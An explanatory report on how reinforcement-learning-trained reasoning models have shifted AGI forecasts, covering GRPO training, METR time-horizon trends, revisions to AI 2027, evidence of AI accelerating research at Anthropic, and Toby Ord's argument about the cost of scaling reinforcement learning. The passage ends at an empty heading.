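# Should progress in RL-trained reasoning models shorten or lengthen forecasts of AGI arrival?

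## Reasoning models and how AGI forecasts moved after them

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1, in September 2024. Over the following year and a half, forecasters repeatedly revised their dates for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually all the cognitive work people do. Some chose earlier dates and others later ones, often after looking at the same results.

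### Training a reasoning model

In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. This gives it broad knowledge and fluent language but does little to favor a correct proof over a plausible wrong one.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts tasks, a program checks the results, and the training algorithm reinforces whatever led to success. The program might compare the final answer to a math problem with the known one, or run code against a set of tests. Developers trained earlier chatbots with a different kind of reinforcement learning, in which human raters judged which answers were more helpful. A checking program costs far less than a rater, so a developer can run it millions of times.

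The last ingredient, inference scaling, improves a finished model's answers by using more computation on each one. One method is to sample many answers and keep the most common. This raised the score of an older model, Minerva, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of math problems, but the gains flatten before 100 samples, as the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown noted in *RL for LLMs*. Longer chains of reasoning have allowed further scaling. By Brown's account, o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes, and OpenAI's model for the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours, while the agent software of 2026 runs for days or weeks.

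### One training step

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its recipe in detail. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe an experimental model, R1-Zero, that went straight from pre-training to RLVR, with no human-written solutions to imitate. The algorithm was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt against the model's other attempts at the same question. A step runs as follows:

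1. The model writes a group of attempts at one question.
2. The checking program gives each attempt a reward *r*, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. (DeepSeek added a reward for correct formatting, which the example below leaves out.)
3. The algorithm computes an "advantage" for each attempt: *A* = (*r* − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).
4. It then adjusts the model so that the words in attempts with a positive advantage become more likely, and the words in attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

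Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are correct. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The two upward pushes and the six downward ones cancel exactly. (This uses the standard deviation that divides by the size of the group, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) defines it. Dividing by seven instead of eight would shrink the numbers slightly and change nothing else.)

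Two other terms keep the step small. The first stops the algorithm from rewarding further change once a word's probability has moved a set distance in the favored direction. The second penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, though many developers drop this penalty, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025).

If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The developer therefore needs problems that the model can solve sometimes but not always. If only one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage rises to about +2.65, so rare successes are reinforced more strongly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a bias, since dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that the model gets nearly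 all right or nearly all wrong. Every word in an attempt also shares the same advantage, so if a correct solution includes three pages on an approach that failed, training reinforces those pages too.

According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, each covering 32 questions with 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard high-school contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its attempts also grew much longer. R1-Zero began to check its own work and try alternative approaches, and at one point its use of the word "wait" suddenly jumped. DeepSeek had not directly rewarded any of this behavior, but longer, more careful chains ended in right answers more often.

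### What o1, o3 and R1 showed

OpenAI's o1 scored about 70% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, matching people with PhDs in the relevant fields. GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing the year before. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, which scored about 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems of which earlier models could solve almost none. o3 also passed ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles that most people find easy, but the computation cost about $4,500 per question. A year later OpenAI matched that result for $11 per question.

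These releases showed that the approach worked, but OpenAI kept the method to itself. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 replicated many of o1's results, and the company publicly released the model along with smaller versions. Guo and colleagues concluded that the method needed hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation, but not large-scale human annotation. An early outside estimate put the cost of the computation for R1's reinforcement learning at about $1 million. Any competent laboratory could now copy the method, and by October 2025 *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* was calling GRPO, R1's training algorithm, the "workhorse" of the field. The largest companies could afford to spend perhaps a thousand times more on the same process, so a forecaster could reasonably expect the early gains to continue for some time.

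The R1 results also gave an early hint that reinforcement learning on reasoning may improve other skills less. R1-Zero was weak at writing and open-ended questions, so DeepSeek built R1 in several stages, which Guo and colleagues tested separately. The stage devoted to reinforcement learning on reasoning raised the contest math score from 59.0% to 74.0%. On two tests of how well answers please users, one score rose from 50.1 to 55.8 and the other fell from 77.0 to 73.2. The large gains on those tests came later, when DeepSeek also trained on general material.

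### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

The best-known public record of AGI forecasts is Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), a question on a site that pools its users' predictions. At the start of 2025 the median answer was July 2031. After o3 and R1 it moved closer, to April 2030. By late October 2025 it had moved back to June 2033, as the page of a companion question by the Metaculus user Anthony (2020) shows, and by January 2026 it was November 2033, later than at the start of 2025. The middle half of the October distribution ran from October 2028 to June 2045, a spread of almost 17 years, so a shift of two or three years is modest by comparison.

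Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the research and careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, tried in January 2026 to explain why forecasts had lengthened. In his account, the main disappointment was limited transfer, or improvement on tasks a model was not trained on. People had some reason to hope that training on checkable problems would also help with messier work, because training chatbots to follow instructions had generalized surprisingly well. But the new models got much better at math and code and still couldn't book a flight or organize an event. A senior employee at an AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened his forecast, since it nearly ruled out one path to very rapid gains.

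Wiblin's other reasons concerned computation. More than two-thirds of the improvement seemed to come from letting models work longer on each question, and companies could make the jump from almost no thinking time to a minute only once. The training also looked expensive, according to estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, and the world did not have enough chips to scale it up another thousandfold. An older worry was that models do not learn on the job as a new employee does. Wiblin was not sure that any of this justified the pessimism, because AI companies had run into diminishing returns several times before and had found something else to scale each time.

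Wiblin's explanation was out of date within weeks. Coding agents, models that carry out long programming tasks with little supervision, had improved sharply in late 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Code became popular over the winter holidays. In early February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released stronger agentic models on the same day. Wiblin reported in an update that experts were shortening their timelines again. He suspected they were overcorrecting somewhat, and thought the models might have crossed a threshold of usefulness without any change in the underlying pace of progress. He had already noted that success with such agents would reflect direct training on those tasks, so it would not confirm the original hope of transfer.

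The Metaculus median also moved earlier, from April 2033 on February 26, according to a copy of the page at Longterm Wiki, to September 2032 on March 15, according to a later copy. The March figure predates the models and mathematical results of the following summer and autumn. Some prominent forecasters have since moved a good deal further. By November, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027* expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis was speaking of AGI in two to three years, according to *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026).

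Metaculus users are predicting when a single system will pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person. The system must also assemble a complicated model car by robot and score highly on a broad exam and a set of programming problems. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticizes this definition as too strict in one way and too lenient in another. The robotics condition could delay the date until long after AI can do most remote jobs. But the conditions don't test long independent projects or original scientific insight, so a system might meet them all and still be unable to do those jobs. The forecasters also seem to be unusually interested in AI.

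A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, gives more reason for skepticism. It asked 475 AI researchers how likely it was that scaling up current approaches would achieve AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely," as Voss (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*. The survey appeared in March 2025, when reasoning models were about six months old, and it is unclear whether respondents counted RLVR as a current approach. More importantly, the question didn't specify a date, so someone who expected a new method to deliver AGI in 2029 and someone who expected to wait until 2080 could both have answered "very unlikely." The result is decent evidence that most researchers thought something was missing, but weak evidence about how long it would take to find.

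### Why the same result moves forecasts in opposite directions

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt lengthened his forecast even though he thought progress that year had been somewhat faster than the historical rate. He judged progress by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Before the year began, he had seen good arguments for very fast progress because companies were about to scale up reinforcement learning enormously, and it had seemed plausible that models would reach a time horizon of eight hours by the time he wrote. Progress fell well short of that, so he came to think AGI before 2029 was substantially less likely. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead used the same measure in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* but shortened their forecasts,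 because coding agents had improved faster than they expected.

As a hypothetical example, suppose two people agree that AGI will arrive once the time horizon has doubled ten more times. One expects a doubling every seven months and so predicts AGI in 70 months. The other expects a doubling every two months and predicts it in 20. If both then learn that the true rate is one doubling every four months, they should both change their forecasts to 40 months, which shortens the first by 30 months and lengthens the second by 20.

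Real forecasters rarely know the true rate of progress, which leaves them more room to disagree. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast a pace between the two possibilities. In August 2025 he predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, but the score had already reached 94% by September. Such a miss is a reason to expect faster progress on benchmarks, but it is a reason to expect AGI sooner only to the extent that benchmark scores reflect progress toward AGI.

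Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away, disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about what the scores mean, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. On a view like Erdil's, a jump in math or coding scores can be real and impressive but barely change the expected date of AGI. The same jump should change a forecast of automated programming much more, because the skill being tested is close to the one being forecast.

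The choice of milestone can shift a forecast by decades, although its effect is hard to separate from that of the choice of forecasters. In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that could handle at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in desk occupations across the economy, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert and the median forecaster with a strong track record both put the chance that such AI will exist before 2100 at 80%. Assuming that it does, the experts' median date was 2050 and the forecasters' was 2047, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Both dates are some 15 years or more later than the Metaculus median from three months earlier, even though the panel's definition requires no robotics. At the other extreme, in September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen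 Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither defined the term.

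## The case for shorter forecasts from faster progress and automated AI research

Reasoning models could bring AGI closer in two ways. Benchmark scores began to rise faster after 2024, most of all in programming, so extending the trend now gives an earlier date for any given level of ability. Reasoning models may also create a feedback loop, because AI companies do much of their research by writing code and running experiments, and a model that is good at both helps build its successor.

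Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early version of this argument in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series he published in June 2024, three months before o1. He attributed progress to more computation, better algorithms and what he called "unhobbling." He thought chatbots looked much less capable than they were because they had to give the first answer they produced, and that developers could bring out this ability by letting them reason at length, use tools and operate a computer. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected automated researchers to then make a decade of algorithmic progress in about a year. Reasoning models and coding agents have since provided much of the unhobbling he described. The evidence on automated research is newer and harder to interpret.

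### The speedup on benchmarks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives software tasks to skilled people, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to models. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of the time people took. The model's time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR first estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year. The leading horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. An early 2026 essay, *METR Time Horizons*, had already noted the tenfold rate and predicted that growth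 would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending. METR's November estimate shows no sign of that slowdown yet.

The pace surprised even Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR. In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, her median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) called her forecasts much too conservative. The estimate's 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks long enough to challenge the model. November's 27 hours is close to her original guess, but the two figures are only roughly comparable because the tasks changed.

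Fithian (2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This inflates the older part of the trend, but it cannot explain the fast growth since March 2025, because the leading models had already passed that range by then.

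METR also treats the human times as exact, though they are often guesses or averages of a few attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, and METR has not published the data needed to check this.

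Neither reanalysis addresses the complaint that the tasks are too tidy. Real work rarely comes as a self-contained problem with a checkable answer, yet Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people often share the graph as a sign that AI may soon replace many knowledge workers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from METR's data with figures from OpenAI and Google on their employees' own research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizon for the same models was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. For the best model of September 2026, the projection was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's estimate of about 12 minutes. Critics replied that Anthropic might be far ahead and that some of the workplace tasks might be impossible. Even if both points are right, a gap this wide makes it unsafe to read a 27-hour horizon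 as the ability to take over 27 hours of a researcher's work.

Epoch AI, in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), looked for a speedup in four measures. Two were METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch built the other two, one from math tests and one from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning programming problems. Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each measure's data, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months.

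In three of the four cases the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the speedup is well supported, though its exact size is uncertain. It's also hard to tell whether reinforcement learning, long chains of reasoning or inference computation caused it, because companies began scaling up all three within the same few months.

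Progress on WeirdML V2 did not accelerate. On this benchmark, models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, conditions that recent training had not targeted. But Epoch had only about a year of earlier results for comparison, so it could have missed a real change. The three measures on which progress did accelerate focus heavily on math and programming, where a program can check the answers and companies have concentrated their training. Epoch warned that progress on other kinds of work may not have accelerated as much. This is a serious limitation for forecasting AGI, though it matters less to someone who expects AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy.

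### From faster coding to faster research

That route depends on how much the models help real engineers, which METR has tried to measure directly. In a randomized trial in early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Newer models speed developers up, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), but the trial method no longer works well. Some developers declined to take part or held back the tasks they most expected AI to accelerate, so the raw data probably understate the gain. Many now run several agents at once, which makes the time spent on any one task hard to interpret.

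The gains reported inside the companies are much larger. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. By autumn its staff informally reported that internal models made them about 12 times as productive. The 2025 trial is a good reason to be wary of such reports. In May, METR (2026) criticized a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report, citing its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers to such questions.

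METR staff then worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

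The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025 it had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR's staff guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. They were confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, and they found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

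Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could help other developers. Much of the hidden evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and the redactions also cover the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The speedup itself is therefore better supported than the 80% attributed to AI, because readers can at least see the index and argue about how to analyze it.

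Anthropic does not seem to have exaggerated the speedup from AI in public. Its August risk report described the speedup as considerable but less than double. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR calculated from figures in a private version of the report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR says it is plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

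### Whether the loop can continue

If overall progress doubled, individual researchers would have sped up by far more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backward from METR's estimate. Models improve through more training computation and better algorithms, and AI is mainly speeding up progress on algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If the total doubles from two units to four and computation still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three. Cotra uses a range of two to three times because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

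Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, so that the pace of discovery is proportional to √(labor × experiment computation), then labor has to increase by the square of the desired speedup. Two to three times faster algorithmic progress therefore takes four to nine times as much effective labor. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and Cotra's final guess is about ten times as much labor. She compares this to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside. Her guess is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff report, but both numbers are too rough for the match to be strong evidence.

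The square root matters a great deal here. With that formula, enough extra labor can always make up for a shortage of chips. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, examined the less friendly possibility in a 2025 essay on compute bottlenecks. Economists often write output as

*Y* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where *L* is labor, *K* is computation for experiments, and ρ describes how easily one replaces the other. As ρ approaches zero, this becomes the square-root formula. If ρ is negative, there is a ceiling: with *K* fixed, even unlimited labor can multiply the pace by no more than 2^(−1/ρ). That is 2 times for ρ = −1, 4 times for ρ = −0.5 and 32 times for ρ = −0.2.

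Economists estimated ρ from ordinary industries and modest changes in inputs, and Davidson did not think their estimates would apply to a sudden abundance of AI researchers. Better algorithms reduce the computation each experiment needs, and better researchers waste fewer experiments. He also pointed out that for years companies had been able to run fewer and fewer experiments near the scale of their largest models, yet algorithmic progress had not clearly slowed. He tentatively concluded that a shortage of computation would not stop the loop until a late stage.

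METR's estimate gives this argument some support. If AI has already made algorithmic progress two to three times as fast, a ceiling of two looks too low. A ceiling of four would fit the estimate but would still stop the loop fairly soon. Research also involves more than code and chips. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its employees found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

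### The revisions to *AI 2027*

The best-documented forecasts built on this loop come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which AI fully automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. They considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, but their medians were somewhat later. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030.

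In December 2025 they published a new model with later dates. It forecast when AI would reach the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. Most of the delay came from the modeling, as they now assumed that partly automated research would speed up progress less than they had thought.

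Quantitative progress was also slower than the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, first estimated it at about 65% of the predicted pace and later raised the estimate to 75%.

In April 2026 the medians moved earlier, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. The change was partly a response to new evidence, since recent models had stayed on the faster trend and METR had remeasured it with more tasks. Kokotajlo and colleagues cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. But Kokotajlo also changed an assumption. He had assumed that an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, and he reduced this to one year because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Someone else could reasonably have seen the same model and kept the three-year requirement.

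The August update barely changed the dates but replaced the main method. Nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, turned to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers' work. Their simple version assumes that (uplift − 1), the gain over working without AI, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's inputs were an uplift of 2x today, a doubling time of five months and a requirement of 20x:

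1. Today's gain is 2 − 1 = 1, and the required gain is 20 − 1 = 19.
2. The number of doublings needed is log₂(19/1) ≈ 4.25.
3. At five months each, they take about 21 months, which leads from August 2026 to May 2028.

The 2x was a compromise between METR's follow-up trial, which suggested 1.04x to 1.2x, and Anthropic's April survey, which averaged 4x. METR considered its own result too low. Starting from 1.2x would add about a year, making the wait roughly 33 months. Keeping 2x but using the 3.5-month doubling time that the authors derived from Anthropic's surveys would shorten it to 15 months. An error in the starting estimate therefore changes the result fairly little, but the result requires the gain to keep doubling at the same rate until AI can do all of the engineers' coding.

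METR's assessment of Anthropic in November undermined these forecasts. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, five months ahead of the original scenario. In August, the chance of this happening by November was under 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one. All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This milestone is harder than the Automated Coder, and three months earlier Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give AI that can automate all white-collar work a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028.

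New but narrow evidence clearly drove this revision. The authors checked the revision with several methods, which mostly pointed to dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. Those methods draw heavily on METR's estimate, Anthropic's staff surveys or Anthropic's graph of how much of its research it has automated, so their agreement adds less confidence than agreement among independent methods would. If that graph overstates Anthropic's progress, several of the methods will be wrong.

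Ryan Greenblatt has also revised his forecast in both directions. When he lengthened it in August 2025, he estimated that year's doubling time at 135 days, compared with 185 in 2024 and about 210 historically. By the following spring he had shortened it again and expected an Automated Coder slightly earlier than Lifland did. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt still expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026, so METR's estimate was well above his range too.

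### What company leaders predict

The heads of the leading companies were forecasting early dates before most of this evidence existed. By April 2025 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, as Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in the scenario. In January 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei said AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027. In September 2026 he urged AI companies to slow down, on the grounds that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of creating their successors. In November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress.

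OpenAI's Sam Altman went further on July 25, 2026, telling a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026) disputes this. Claims like Altman's help sell a company's products and shares, so they are weak evidence on their own. But company leaders also see internal models and data that outsiders don't, and METR's findings at Anthropic fit what Amodei had been saying.

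Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has usually been the most cautious of the three. In 2025 he repeatedly said that AGI might still need one or two major breakthroughs. Even his recent estimate of two to three years is a little later than the AI Futures Project's. A trend line would not reveal a missing breakthrough, because models could keep doubling their time horizons for another year and still lack it. Faster research might, however, also help someone find it.

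## The case for longer forecasts from the cost of reinforcement learning

Anyone who extends a trend line assumes that companies can keep paying for whatever drives it. In late 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that companies would soon be unable to do so for reinforcement learning. In his view the early gains were cheap only because companies started out spending almost nothing on it, and further gains of the same size would cost many times more. If he is right, part of the speedup since 2024 was temporary, and forecasts that extend it put AGI too early.

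### How little a long attempt teaches

Ord began with the information a model has to learn from, in an essay that the Oxford AI Governance Initiative published as *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pre-training, a model can learn from every token, meaning a word or piece of a word. Ord estimates that each one supplies about 3 bits of new information for most of the training, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. In RLVR, the model may write thousands of tokens before it gets a single right-or-wrong verdict. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, that verdict supplies on average

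−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

This equals 1 bit when *p* is 50%, 0.81 when it is 25% and only 0.08 when it is 1%.

DeepSeek's models used 12,000 tokens or more on each contest math problem, which Ord rounded to 10,000. One bit per 10,000 tokens is 30,000 times less information per token than pre-training provides. For agents working on software tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guessed a million tokens per attempt, which makes the gap a hundred times larger.

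Ord noted that this is a limit on the information available to a model, which may not absorb everything that pre-training offers. Partial credit could supply more than one bit, and learning whether a program worked may be worth more than learning the exact wording of a hasty online comment. The argument gives a reason to expect reinforcement learning to need a lot of compute, but it doesn't establish how much.

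### Reading the price off OpenAI's charts

For that, Ord turned to two graphs that OpenAI published with o1. Both show its score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, one as inference computation increases and the other as reinforcement learning does. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compared their slopes:

1. With 100 times more inference computation, the score rose from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points per tenfold increase.
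2. With 100 times more reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase.
3. The second slope is roughly half the first, so going from 20% to 80% takes four tenfold increases instead of two. That is 10,000 times more reinforcement learning.

If the slope isn't rounded to half, the answer is about 4,300 times. A later OpenAI chart shows scores rising from 26% to 88% between o1 and o3 over four tenfold increases in computation, which implies about 7,400 times. Ord's figure is somewhat high but roughly right. OpenAI first published the graphs without numbers on the computation axis, but a later version with relative labels confirmed that each graph covers a hundredfold range. The slopes are measured, but only on one company's models and one kind of math test.

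The next step is much less certain. Each GPT generation up to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pre-training compute than the one before, and Ord estimated how much more reinforcement learning would give a similar boost. He relied on a 2021 paper on board games and a 2023 analysis by Epoch AI, both published before o1, which estimated that 1,000 times more inference compute matches 100 times more training compute. A thousandfold increase is three tenfold increases. Reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference does, so it would need six, or 1,000,000 times more compute. Ord called this an educated guess. If 100 times more inference compute were enough, the result would be 10,000 instead.

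His budget example needs only arithmetic. Suppose pre-training costs 1 unit and a company repeatedly increases its reinforcement learning tenfold:

| Reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Total multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 → 0.1 | 1.01 → 1.1 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 → 1 | 1.1 → 2 | 1.8 |
| 1 → 10 | 2 → 11 | 5.5 |
| 10 → 100 | 11 → 101 | 9.2 |

On Ord's slopes, each row brings about the same improvement, but the first adds 9% to the cost and the third multiplies it by 5.5. Companies keep their figures secret, so it is uncertain where they stood in this table. Ord relied on a chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, which suggested that xAI was using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. He thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not far behind. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, published in October 2025, Ord expected cheap scaling to end after one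 more tenfold increase. In the November revision, he allowed for one or two.

### What happened to the scale-up

In *How far can reasoning models scale*, Josh You of Epoch AI had forecast a slowdown in May 2025 on simpler grounds. OpenAI had trained o3 with ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1 and released it only four months later. He argued that such a pace would soon use up all the computation available for training. Using R1 as a rough guide to where companies stood, he put its reinforcement learning at about 6 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure training, and the largest training runs of any kind at over 10²⁶. Tenfold increases every three to five months would close that gap, a factor of about 170, in 7 to 11 months. After that, reinforcement learning could grow only as fast as total training computation, or about fourfold a year.

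Even the starting point was uncertain. You's estimate put the compute for R1's reinforcement learning at about 20% of its pre-training compute, while *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) gives 3.75% for R1-Zero.

Spending does appear to have caught up at some companies. Besides xAI's chart, the evidence includes a disclosure by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, that it used more computation on the later training of its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pre-training the model it started from (Digital Applied, 2026). In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel (2026) still attributed major gains to scaling up reinforcement learning in *RL Environments and RL for Science*. By November, Lambert (2026) was warning in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that fewer and fewer groups could afford the full process, much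 as had happened with pre-training by early 2023.

Josh You also thought that progress might slow once this happened, unless better data and algorithms made up the difference. But METR's time horizons were still growing at the faster pace in November 2026. In December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He credited much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning, though a reply there points out that Anthropic's largest models may be exceptions.

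The largest training runs had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by May 2025. Some leading models of 2026 were therefore much better than their predecessors without using more computation than the biggest runs of a year and a half earlier. This is consistent with Ord's slopes, which describe how much performance improves with more computation when the method stays the same. But as long as researchers keep finding better methods, progress need not be slow even if reinforcement learning requires a lot of computation.

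Anthropic also released figures that show how much the early scale-up of reinforcement learning improved models for the compute it used. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's record of pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. The test settings varied, so a gap of three points means little, but the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is harder to dismiss.

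### Ceilings that move

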